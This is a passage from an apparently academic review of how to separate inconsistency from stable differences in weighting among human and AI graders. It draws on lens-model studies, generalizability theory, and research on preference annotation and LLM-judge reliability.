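In the temperature question, the short answer was one point ahead on correctness and two points behind on polish. With weights of 3 and 1, Ana's total for it is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives her a 73% chance of choosing it if her noise has the standard size. A third grader, Carla, has weights of 6 and 2 but twice as much noise. Her chance is also 73%, and if neither grader leans towards one position, their chances match on every other pair too. If Carla's noise fell to Ana's level, her chance would rise to 88%, but Ana's would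 rise to the same level if she kept her weights and halved her noise. However many pairs they judge once each, their choices can't separate stronger preferences from less noise.

One grader's larger fitted weights therefore don't show that the grader cares more about everything. The direction of the weights, meaning their ratios to one another, can still be compared between graders. Ana and Carla, for example, both give correctness three times the weight of polish. Weller and Barkett used cosine similarity to compare language models with a bank, and Cao and colleagues used correlation to compare the fitted weights of AI judges. Both measures ignore the overall size of the weights.

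Repeated verdicts avoid the rest of the problem by measuring inconsistency directly. If Ana really had a 73% chance of choosing the short answer each time, she would give the same verdict twice on about 61% of such pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). If she actually does so on 95% of them, most of what the regression treated as noise must be stable preferences that the cues didn't capture. Repeated verdicts still don't give her weights an absolute size, because a preference has no natural unit.

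Some language models offer a partial shortcut because researchers can read the probability they assign to each verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, worked with the log-odds of these probabilities, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). In a slightly simplified form, their model for judge *j* on item *i* is

$$\text{log-odds}_{ij} = a_j q_i + b_j + \text{condition effects} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

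where $q_i$ is how strongly the panel of judges as a whole favours one response, $a_j$ is how strongly this judge follows the panel, and $b_j$ is its general leaning. The condition effects cover changes such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric. A log-odds value carries more information than a bare choice, so the researchers can estimate a judge's slope $a_j$ separately from the variance of its residual ε. A weak response to the panel's preference and a large residual no longer look the same.

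This is useful but doesn't replace repeats, because the residual may still contain a judge's stable peculiarities about particular items. And since $q_i$ comes from the judges, with no answer key, a bias they all share becomes part of the preference each is supposed to follow.

### Yes/no judgments with a known outcome

The lens model equation needs an adjustment when both the judgment and the truth are yes or no. Hamm and Yang (2017), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, point out that linear regression is not optimal in such cases. Both had already helped to apply a logistic version in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*. With the notation simplified, it is

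$$r_a = G\,m_e m_s + C_1\,u_e u_s + C_2\,m_e u_s + C_3\,u_e m_s$$

The subscript *e* stands for the true outcome and *s* for the nurse. Each *m* is the standard deviation of a model's predicted probabilities divided by that of the actual yes/no values, and takes the place of R. Each *u* is the corresponding ratio for the residuals. G is again the policy match, and $C_1$ the unmodelled agreement. The last two are the cross terms, which are zero in the linear version but not here, because logistic predictions are a curved function of the cues.

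In the study, 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students judged whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration. The researchers drew 20 cases from real hospital admissions and showed five of them twice. Participants judged all 25 presentations on paper and then, within about a week, with a computerised mannequin that breathed audibly and groaned or spoke, beside a monitor showing its vital signs. The correct answer was "at risk" if hospital records showed that the patient later died, needed intensive or high-dependency care, or had to be resuscitated.

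The nurses' judgments were less accurate with the mannequin, correlating with the outcomes at 0.50, compared with 0.55 on paper. Average G fell from 0.72 to 0.69, while $m_s$ hardly changed (0.88 and 0.86). In the repeated cases, the correlation between first and second judgments was also similar, at 0.78 on paper and 0.74 with the mannequin, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers tentatively concluded that the nurses were no less consistent with the mannequin but used the vital signs in a way that matched the outcomes less well.

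The drop in G was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers noted two possible explanations for it. The nurses might have taken in fewer of the mannequin's cues, or they might have taken them in but combined them less well. The equation can't separate these explanations.

Multiplying the averages for the paper cases gives about 0.47 for the first term, out of a total accuracy of 0.55. The $C_3$ term adds roughly 0.05, more than the $C_1$ and $C_2$ terms together, so leaving out the cross terms would have understated the accuracy.

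The study also had too few cases for stable logistic regressions. It used only twenty different patients, whose cues were strongly correlated, and the researchers had to leave the patient's level of consciousness out of the analysis. The median nurse's $m_s$ was still 0.999. A logistic regression on so few cases can often separate the yeses from the noes almost perfectly by chance, so this figure is probably weak evidence about the nurses' control. The repeated cases were better evidence, even though there were only five.

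### Splitting variance by its source

Working through every pair of graders becomes cumbersome when there are more than two. Researchers can instead split the variance of all the scores at once using *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They treat each feature of the grading that could have been different, such as the grader, the occasion or the wording of the instructions, as a source of variance, and estimate how much comes from each source and from combinations of them.

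Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how this works for AI judges. In the example, three models score 120 written requests under four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 scores. The table matches the components to the terms of the lens model. The percentages illustrate the method and do not measure real judges.

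| Source of variance | Counterpart in the lens model | Share in Kishore's example |
|---|---|---|
| Response | What all the graders agree on, for good or bad reasons | 67.5% |
| Grader | Level difference | 4.8% |
| Response × grader | Stable difference, whether in weights, cue perception or unmodelled habits | 9.5% |
| Wording, alone or with grader | Level difference that depends on the instructions | 3.8% |
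| Response × wording, alone or with grader | Judgment policy or cue perception that shifts with the instructions | 7.7% |
| Run | Inconsistency, plus any other unexplained error | 6.7% |

The "×" rows are about ranking. A large response × grader component means that the models disagree about which responses are better, while a large grader component means only that some models are harsher. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends recalibrating or removing a model whose average is far from the others', but looking closely at particular cases when the interaction is large.

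Reliability depends on which components count as error. For someone who reruns one model with one wording, only the run component counts as error. Level differences are left out because they don't affect ranking, so the reliability is (67.5 + 9.5 + 7.7)/(67.5 + 9.5 + 7.7 + 6.7), or 0.93. Someone who wants the ranking to hold for other models and wordings also has to count the model and wording interactions as error. The reliability is then 67.5 divided by the same total, or 0.74.

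On average, two different models with different wordings would correlate at 0.74, and each has a repeat reliability of 0.93. Correcting for unreliability by dividing 0.74 by √(0.93 × 0.93) gives 0.80, the correlation expected without run-to-run variation. The remaining gap between 0.80 and 1 comes from stable differences between models and wordings. Kishore's planning calculations support this. Averaging five runs of a single setup raises the 0.74 only to 0.78, whereas averaging four scores from two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88.

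Telling the two errors apart requires each grader to score the same text more than once. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from seven providers to score the same material and split the variance in scores into components, but the leftover component contains both random noise and stable differences in how particular models interpret particular texts.

The method also treats scores as evenly spaced, which is questionable for a short scale with many scores at the top. Estimates from only a few graders are very rough. With three models, Kishore estimated the grader component at 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.14.

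More seriously, a shared bias counts as signal. Kishore gave all three simulated models a bias toward length. Their averaged scores still had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average of three simulated human raters, which is excellent by the usual standards. Kishore detected the bias only by regressing the gap between the AI and human scores on length. Each additional standard deviation of length raised the AI score by 0.23 points relative to the human score. Generalizability theory can show how much of the disagreement is stable, but identifying what the stable part consists of still requires estimating how much weight graders give to each cue.

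### A perfect coefficient for any judge

Reliability figures for an AI judge are easy to produce but also easy to misread, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. In a pilot, Zhu had a judge score 20 responses twice. The scores were identical, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000. It would have been 1.000 whatever the judge's quality, even for a program that scored answers by counting their words. In lens terms, the result shows that the judge had no inconsistency under one fixed prompt, but gives no information about its weights.

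The main experiment concerned a different statistic, *KR-20*, a standard coefficient for tests that needs neither repeats nor an answer key. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 which claims were present. KR-20 measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. On the 180 answers with usable output, it was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which Zhu knew because the answers were constructed. A perfect judge would also have scored about 0.52, so that figure does not measure the judge's reliability.

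The reliability coefficient KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only the spread in quality among the answers, and the coefficient moved from about 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore suggests also computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, to see what an error-free judge would have scored. Comparing the judge's verdicts directly with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient.

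Zhu proposes that teams without an answer key have the judge score the same responses under several paraphrases of the instructions. This can reveal variation even in a judge that never changes its verdict under a fixed prompt. In a simulation of such a judge, reliability across three wordings averaged 0.865, compared with the 1.000 that reruns of a fixed prompt would have given. But three wordings aren't enough to rely on, since reliability ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90% of simulated studies. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings.

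### Do graders weigh and add at all?

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Elke Kurz had a more basic objection to regression models of judgment, as Scholten and colleagues relate. They doubted that people carefully weigh every available cue when simpler strategies can predict about as well. Regression also doesn't describe the order in which people look for cues or when they stop looking. In a strategy called *take-the-best*, a person compares two options on the most trustworthy cue, decides on that cue alone if the options differ, and moves on to the next cue only if they tie.

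Suppose Ben now checks correctness first and considers polish only when both responses are right or both are wrong. If every response is either polished or plain, with nothing in between, a formula that gives correctness a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 1 will reproduce all his choices. The formula predicts his verdicts perfectly but misdescribes how he reaches them, since he ignores polish whenever only one response is right.

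This objection matters little for separating inconsistency from policy, because Ben's verdicts are stable and the formula predicts them. It matters more to anyone who reads the weights as a record of what Ben attended to, or who plans to retrain him on that basis. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly concede that if a person doesn't combine cues by adding them, it may be difficult or impossible to say how important any single cue was.

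The evidence only partly supports the critics. Scholten and colleagues cite experiments by Arndt Bröder in which more than half of the participants used take-the-best only under tight constraints, such as having to pay for each cue and seeing the cues one after another. In the other settings, most people weighed and added the cues. Grading long answers may be closer to the constrained settings, because reading takes effort and graders come across the cues gradually. An annotator who finds a serious error in the second paragraph may well stop there. Response times could help settle this, and Scholten and colleagues' alternative to the regression model uses them alongside the choices.

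### A study design that separates the errors

To separate the two errors, a study should first have every grader judge every item. If Ana grades only cooking questions and Ben only chemistry, nobody can tell a harsh grader from a weak set of answers. For example, four graders could each score the same 300 responses, then score 100 of them again in a new order after enough time to forget their first scores. For an AI judge, some reruns should keep everything identical to measure inconsistency. Others should change the wording and the order of the responses to measure how much the verdicts depend on them.

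The graders should also rate the cues separately from their overall verdicts, as the AI judges did for Cao and colleagues. An answer key or an independent specialist should supply a second set of cue values. The researcher can then fit each grader's policy twice, once with each set. If Ben gives correctness a large weight when the regression uses his own ratings but a small one when it uses the key, he cares about correctness but is bad at detecting errors. If the weight is small both times, he probably doesn't care much about correctness. Graders may adjust their cue ratings to justify a verdict they have already given, so half of them should rate the cues first. All the graders should also repeat some cue ratings, because careless ratings tend to shrink the fitted weights.

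Researchers need a reference standard to determine whose weights are wrong. If that standard consists of human verdicts, several people should judge each item, and they should judge some items twice, so that researchers can estimate the standard's reliability.

Finally, the researcher should test the fitted policies on items not used to fit them. A rule of thumb cited in the nurses study is five to ten cases per cue. Laubrock had nearly nine per cue for the chat messages, yet the cues predicted the author much less well on held-out messages. With a shorter list of 15 cues for the hotel reviews, the correlation fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. Laubrock also kept texts from the same source together, so that shared topics could not inflate the regressions' performance on the test items. With preference data, the equivalent is to keep all the responses to one prompt on the same side of the split.

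With ten cues, each grader in this example would give 300 first verdicts, 100 repeats and 3,000 cue ratings, not counting any repeats of the cue ratings. The cue ratings take by far the most work. A team that can't collect them can still collect the 100 repeats and use the correction for unreliability to estimate how much of its graders' disagreement would remain if they were perfectly consistent.

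## Which error dominates among human experts?

When experts judge cases with a known outcome, wrong weights reduce their accuracy more than inconsistency does. When people disagree with each other, which error dominates depends on how far they have already tried to settle their differences. Nearly all the evidence comes from older lens model studies, in which people such as doctors, loan officers, weather forecasters and students judged patients, companies or tomorrow's temperature.

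### Accuracy against a known outcome

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper pools lens model studies from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) In the working paper, people's judgments correlated with the outcomes at 0.55 on average. The average policy match (G) was 0.81, the average policy fit (R) was 0.80, and the cues predicted the outcomes with an average $R_e$ of 0.79. Unmodelled agreement (C) averaged only 0.05.

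To compare how much each error reduces accuracy, we can estimate how accurate people would become if only that error disappeared. Karelaia and Hogarth report G × $R_e$, the accuracy people would have with perfect policy fit. For the last column below, we put their averages into the lens model equation with G set to 1, so the values are approximate.

| Group | Tasks | Accuracy | G | R | Accuracy if R were 1 | Accuracy if G were 1 |
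|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| People with no chance to learn the task | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

For novices, the two errors reduce accuracy by about the same amount. For experts, using the right weights would raise accuracy by nearly 0.20, while perfect policy fit would raise it by about 0.02.

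That second figure slightly understates the benefit of consistency. Experts had an average C of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, so their judgments probably contained some valid information that the measured cues missed. Setting R to 1 discards this information along with the lapses. Repeat reliability gives a better estimate of how much lapses alone reduce accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of 0.78 for professionals in several fields in their 2013 meta-analysis. If that figure applies to these experts, removing their lapses would raise their accuracy from 0.49 to 0.49/√0.78, or about 0.55. That gain is still only about a third of what they would gain from the right weights.

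The difficulty of experts' tasks probably explains much of their low G, so the table doesn't show that they know less than novices. Most of the novices' tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues and a chance to practise. All the field studies had more than three cues, and G averaged 0.71 on tasks of that size, compared with 0.88 on smaller ones. After adjusting for C and for how well the cues predicted the outcome, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts matched the best policy about as well as novices did and were more consistent.

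### Differences between fields

Kaufmann and colleagues used a narrower set of 31 studies and 49 tasks. They left out studies that gave people feedback, because managers and doctors often never find out whether they were right. Annotators of chatbot answers are often in the same position. Average accuracy in this set was 0.39.

| Field | Accuracy | Accuracy corrected for measurement error | G | R | $R_e$ |
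|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Education | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Medicine | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Other fields | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The fields differ much more in G than in R. People in the psychology studies were about as consistent as those in other fields, and their cues were about as informative as those in medicine, but they gave weight to the wrong things. This pattern is clearest among the 59 experts in that group, who interpreted lie-detector charts or predicted violence by prisoners and psychiatric patients. Their R averaged 0.85 and their G only 0.17. In one of these studies, 30 psychologists and psychiatrists predicted which of 40 male patients would be violent in their first week in hospital, and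 their predictions correlated 0.12 with the outcome. In a similar study, the correlation for 14 people without clinical training was 0.24.

Meteorologists were at the other extreme, with a G of 0.92 and an R of 0.95. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, whereas a psychologist who predicts violence may never find out. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this difference in feedback may explain why expertise helps in some fields and not in others. The comparison included only nine meteorologists, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

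Correcting for measurement error raises all the averages. The correction accounts for lapses by the judges and, where the standard was a test score or another person's opinion, for errors in the standard. Average R rises from 0.77 to 0.85 overall and from 0.81 to 0.96 in medicine. If the medical figure is right, a weighted sum of the cues captures nearly everything stable in those doctors' judgments, and most of what it misses is inconsistency.

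But some of the reliabilities used in the correction are guesses. For medical studies that reported no reliability, Kaufmann and colleagues used an average of 0.73 from other medical research. For education, psychology and the other fields, they assumed 0.90, which they acknowledge is probably generous. The small correction for psychology therefore partly reflects that assumption.

The correction of G, which raises its average from 0.63 to 0.77, is harder to accept. Random lapses don't correlate with the cues, so they don't bias a judge's fitted weights. They can lower G when a judge has seen few cases, because the weights are then poorly estimated, but with many cases the effect is small. In the medical results, the corrected G, R and $R_e$ are 0.82, 0.96 and 0.92. Their product is 0.72, far above the corrected accuracy of 0.53, whereas using the original G of 0.61 gives 0.54. The uncorrected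 G is probably closer to the truth, which would make wrong weights the doctors' main problem.

### Sixteen insurance managers

A 1976 field study shows what such averages can conceal. Roose and Doherty asked 16 managers of life insurance agencies to judge job applicants from profiles containing 66 cues. The managers judged profiles made from 200 of the 360 files the company supplied, and the researchers kept the other 160 to test the fitted policies. Doherty and colleagues report that R on held-out cases ranged from 0.45 for the least predictable manager to 0.70 for the most predictable. When the researchers averaged the managers' judgments, R was 0.74, higher than for any individual.

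The managers' inconsistency, which averaging reduces, is probably part of the explanation, but averaging also cancels stable habits that only one manager has. If one manager always favours former athletes and another always distrusts them, and athletic history isn't among the cues, both habits lower the managers' individual R but offset each other in the average. The fitted policies were also unreliable, because 200 cases for 66 cues is only about three cases per cue. A low R on new cases may therefore reflect badly estimated weights. Weights are easier to estimate from averaged judgments, which contain less random variation.

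The managers' accuracy was low, with Kaufmann and colleagues listing a correlation of only 0.13 between their judgments and the salesmen's success after a year. If half the variance in each manager's judgments came from lapses, removing all of them would raise the correlation only to 0.13/√0.5, or about 0.18. Making the managers much more consistent would therefore have improved the company's hiring only slightly.

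### When people try to agree

So far the standard for judgments has been an outcome, but Brehmer's experiments on conflict, which he reviewed in 1976, concern people who disagree with each other. As Dhami and Olsson describe the procedure, the experimenter trains two people separately to rely on different cues, then brings them together without telling them that their training differed. For each new case, both state their own judgment aloud, discuss any disagreement until they reach a joint answer, and then privately write down what they now think. If the task has a correct answer, they see it before the next case.

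Neither person's training fits the new cases, so both people have to change. Someone may concede a point aloud without accepting it, so a researcher can compare private judgments from before and after the discussion to distinguish a concession from a change of policy.

As described earlier, these pairs kept disagreeing almost as much as before because they gave up their old policies faster than they adopted new ones, which made them less consistent. An invented example shows how this could happen even if nobody becomes more careless. Suppose polish and correctness vary equally across responses and are uncorrelated, and each grader's lapses have a typical size of 0.5. Ana starts with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on polish, and Ben starts with the reverse. Their G is 0.38, each has an R of 0.90, and their scores correlate at 0.31.

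After several rounds of discussion, Ana has cut her weight on correctness to 0.3 but raised her weight on polish only to 0.25. Ben has cut his weight on polish to 0.3 and raised his weight on correctness only to 0.25. G is now 0.98, so in principle they agree almost completely. But their weights are now so small that lapses of the same size as before make up most of the variation in their scores. R has dropped to 0.62 for each of them, and their agreement has risen only to 0.37. If both had moved to a weight of 0.7 on each cue, their agreement would have reached 0.80.

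People in the experiments changed their policies mainly to become more accurate, and compromised when they couldn't tell who was right. If the cues predicted the answer well and one person already had the best policy, the other learned it. If the cues predicted the answer poorly, both people began to abandon their policies, even if one of them already had the best policy. That person later returned to it as feedback accumulated. Pairs also agreed less on these tasks, which Dhami and Olsson attribute to lower consistency rather than to a larger difference in policy.

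Brehmer concluded that inconsistency keeps people from reaching stable agreement. This is compatible with the studies of experts in which wrong weights were the larger problem, because those studies measured accuracy rather than agreement. Brehmer's pairs had also spent many rounds removing the systematic difference between them, so the disagreement that remained was bound to be mostly inconsistency. Two experts who have never compared their policies are more like Brehmer's pairs at the start of the experiment.

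Leon Rappoport warned in 1969 that disagreements created in the laboratory by an hour of training might behave differently from those that people bring with them. Brehmer reported that many of the laboratory findings also held in real tasks. But an annotator's view of what makes a good answer may still be harder to change than a rule learned in a short training session.

### The dispute over *Noise*

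In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat all unwanted variation between judgments of the same case as error and divide it into three parts. *Level noise* is the difference in overall severity between judges, and *occasion noise* is a single judge's inconsistency from one occasion to another. *Pattern noise* arises when judges rank the same cases differently because, say, one is tougher on repeat offenders and another on people who harm the vulnerable. The three authors say pattern noise is often the largest part.

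The best-known evidence from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein concerns criminal sentences. In a study where the average sentence was seven years, two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. Kahneman told UBS that sentences for a single case could run from 15 days to 15 years, citing an experiment with 208 American federal judges. According to Sibony and Sunstein, the variation between insurance underwriters was five times what was expected.

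These figures show that professionals disagree far more than most people would guess, but not why. A 3.5-year gap between two judges' sentences combines all three kinds of noise. The same judges would have to sentence the same defendants again to show how much of the gap would recur.

Doherty and colleagues accept that stable differences are often the most important source of disagreement, but they object to calling them noise. A judgment policy reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience, and they think people should examine differences between policies before trying to remove them. Sibony and Sunstein also say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes, so the two sides largely agree about where disagreement comes from.

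Studies measure inconsistency differently. Doherty and colleagues equate occasion noise with 1 − R², the share of variance in a judge's judgments that the fitted policy doesn't explain. By that measure, inconsistency would account for between 51% and 80% of the variance for the insurance managers. A repeat reliability of 0.78, the average for professionals, would put it at 22%. The managers may have been unusually inconsistent, but 1 − R² also includes variance from stable habits that the cues don't capture.

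Doherty and colleagues also equate the variance that a judge's fitted policy explains with stable pattern noise, which can't be right for judges who share a policy. Suppose the fitted policies of two graders each produce scores with a variance of 4. If G is 1, the graders have no stable disagreement based on the measured cues. If G is 0.75, a variance of 3 is common to both graders and the remaining 1 is pattern noise. Pattern noise shrinks as G rises, so the two are closely related, although Doherty and colleagues write that nothing in the book corresponds to G.

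The remaining disagreement is about values. Two judges may each have a defensible view of how much a criminal record should count, but a defendant can still reasonably complain if the sentence depends on which judge is on duty. Calling the difference noise makes sense from the defendant's point of view. It makes less sense if the question is which judge is right, because averaging their sentences would give an answer without anyone considering their reasons.

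In practice, both concerns can lead to the same result. Doherty and colleagues describe a US agency whose investigators imposed different fines on trucking companies for identical violations. The investigators learned that they weighed the legal criteria differently, discussed why, and agreed on one formula, which the agency then gave to all its investigators. Their differences may have been honest, but the agency still needed consistent fines.

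### From case profiles to text

Most of these studies gave people the cues, whereas graders of chatbot answers have to find them. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the two situations among tasks with more than three cues:

| How people got the cues | Tasks | Accuracy | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter supplied the values | 67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| People had to infer the values | 27 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

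People who had to work out the cues for themselves used better weights but seemed less consistent. Taken at face value, this would make inconsistency more important in text tasks than in the expert tasks above. But R may also be lower because the researchers' lists of cues were less complete, and the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways. The higher G is encouraging for human graders, but they may still not use good weights when they judge chatbot answers.

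G was lower on tasks with more than three cues, but R was not. The result for R conflicts with the research cited earlier, in which people became less consistent as the number of cues increased. Overfitting may explain part of the conflict, because a regression with more cues can fit more of a judge's lapses by chance and so hide a real loss of consistency.

Graders are probably less consistent when quality is hard to tell from the features of a response. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, people were more consistent when the cues predicted the outcome well, with a correlation of 0.52 between R and $R_e$. They found no such relation in laboratory studies, although Brehmer had claimed one. If the field result applies to grading, graders should be more consistent on arithmetic than on short stories.

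A larger gap is that many questions put to graders have no outcome to check against. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies in which the standard was another person's judgment, so we can infer little from their figures about how closely two experts' policies match each other. If two experts' policies each correlate with the best policy at 0.68, the average for experts, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.08 to 1. The low end occurs when they depart from the best policy in opposite directions.

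The conflict experiments and the evidence in *Noise* are therefore better guides to agreement between graders. They suggest that people who grade text without shared guidelines will disagree mainly because of stable differences between them. If the team discusses its disagreements and rewrites the guidelines, inconsistency should make up a growing share of the remaining disagreement, and inconsistency itself may increase for a while. A team that tests its annotators immediately after retraining could be measuring them when they are least consistent.

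## Which error dominates in human preference data?

When people compare two chatbot answers, they typically disagree on about a third of the pairs. Researchers don't yet know how much of this comes from different priorities and how much from inconsistency, because they have seldom asked the same people to judge the same pairs twice. The few repeated judgments suggest that inconsistency causes much of the disagreement on close pairs. Regressions on people's choices show that stable differences between people also contribute.

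### How often annotators agree

Agreement in the early preference datasets was modest. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives 63% for agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. Agreement averaged 67.0% in *HREF* (2024), where four people judged each pair.

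Reported agreement is higher for some newer datasets. Three PhD students who labelled pairs for *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.89. But its developers had already removed outlying verdicts and the pairs with the most disagreement, so 0.89 overstates how well the annotators agreed. The highest figure comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, where nine annotators scored 300 responses and the average correlation between any two annotators' scores was 0.967. This may be partly because the responses differed a lot in quality, which makes scores correlate more strongly.

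How annotators use ties also matters. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs and left out the one who agreed least with the rest. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two graders. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how large a difference has to be before they pick a winner.

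Agreement also falls when the responses are similar in quality. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer to every question. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six answers to each question. Each pair went to two students, who saw the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. In a related timing study, a comparison took 7.3 minutes on average in the easy set and 10.4 in the hard set.

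Feng and colleagues conclude that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent. Their design can't show this, because no student judged the same pair twice. It measures disagreement between people, together with any effect of the order. Their second measure has the same problem. It is the smallest number of verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, and it averaged 2.2 out of 30 in the easy set and 6.5 out of 30 in the hard set. But a group can produce contradictory verdicts even if every member is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. If Ana compares A with B, Ben compares B with C, and Carla compares C with A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

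Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other people do. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. MultiPref's creators had assumed "no variability in intra-group annotators", yet the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

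Jha's figures are compatible with a stable difference between experts and crowdworkers, but they don't show how large it is, because two matching verdicts are weak evidence that a group has a settled view. Suppose that on every pair, all four people have a 70% chance of choosing one response, a 20% chance of choosing the other and a 10% chance of calling a tie. Among pairs where the two experts agree and the two crowdworkers agree, the groups would still differ about 17% of the time and choose opposite winners about 13% of the time. With a mixture of easy and hard pairs, chance would produce fewer such conflicts.

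Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. If close calls explained all the disagreement, it should have fallen as the gap widened. However, the better model doesn't always write the better answer, so a large gap doesn't guarantee an easy comparison.

### When the same person judges twice

Repeated verdicts can show how much of the disagreement is inconsistency. Suppose Ana picks the first of two responses with probability *p* each time she judges the pair, and Ben picks it with probability *q*. Then

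$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{disagree with each other}} = \underbrace{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}_{\text{disagree with themselves}} + (p-q)^2$$

The self-disagreement term is the average of Ana's rate and Ben's. If Ana picks the first response 90% of the time and Ben picks it 60% of the time, she will contradict herself on 18% of repeats and he will contradict himself on 48%, an average of 33%. They will contradict each other 42% of the time. The additional 9 percentage points come from the stable difference between them. This difference may not reflect different priorities, because Ben may want the same things as Ana but judge less consistently.

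Averaging the same subtraction over many pairs gives an estimate for a whole group, and the method also works with more than two labels. By this measure, inconsistency accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement among the crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study (25.8 of the 33.3 percentage points), though they were labelling hard cases rather than comparing responses.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest test with preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they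 had called it "slightly better".

A person who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time would give the same verdict twice on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical preferences who were both that inconsistent would also agree on 68%. Different people agreed at about that rate in AlpacaFarm and *HREF*, so inconsistency alone could produce as much disagreement as those datasets contain.

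This comparison is only suggestive. With 75 pairs, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" apparently counted as a failure to repeat, though it is much smaller than switching to the other answer. In the full study, participants called 18% of pairs ties. If they did so as often in the second session, more than half of the 24 failures would be changes to a tie. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study doesn't measure how often people agree on the same pairs.

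The study also gives a rough estimate of how much of people's strong preferences a fitted policy can explain. It fitted weights to 12 features, such as how relevant the remembered facts were and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The weights correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among participants whose choices were not used in the fitting. A person who makes their usual choice 85% of the time will make the same choice twice about 74% of the time, close to the observed 73.9%. A perfect model of people's stable preferences would therefore be right about 85% of the time. The remaining 15 points would be inconsistency, while the 12 points between 73% and 85% would be stable preferences that the shared weights missed, including differences between participants.

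Another repeat study points towards stable differences between annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were in form, in meaning and overall. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in the opposite order, and gave much the same ratings as before. Yet different annotators agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning. They probably had different but stable ideas of what makes two answers mean the same thing.

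The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured similarity ratings and the other measured preferences. A person may have a settled idea of what "similar" means but not of which of two decent answers is better. The pairs repeated in the similarity study may also have been easier.

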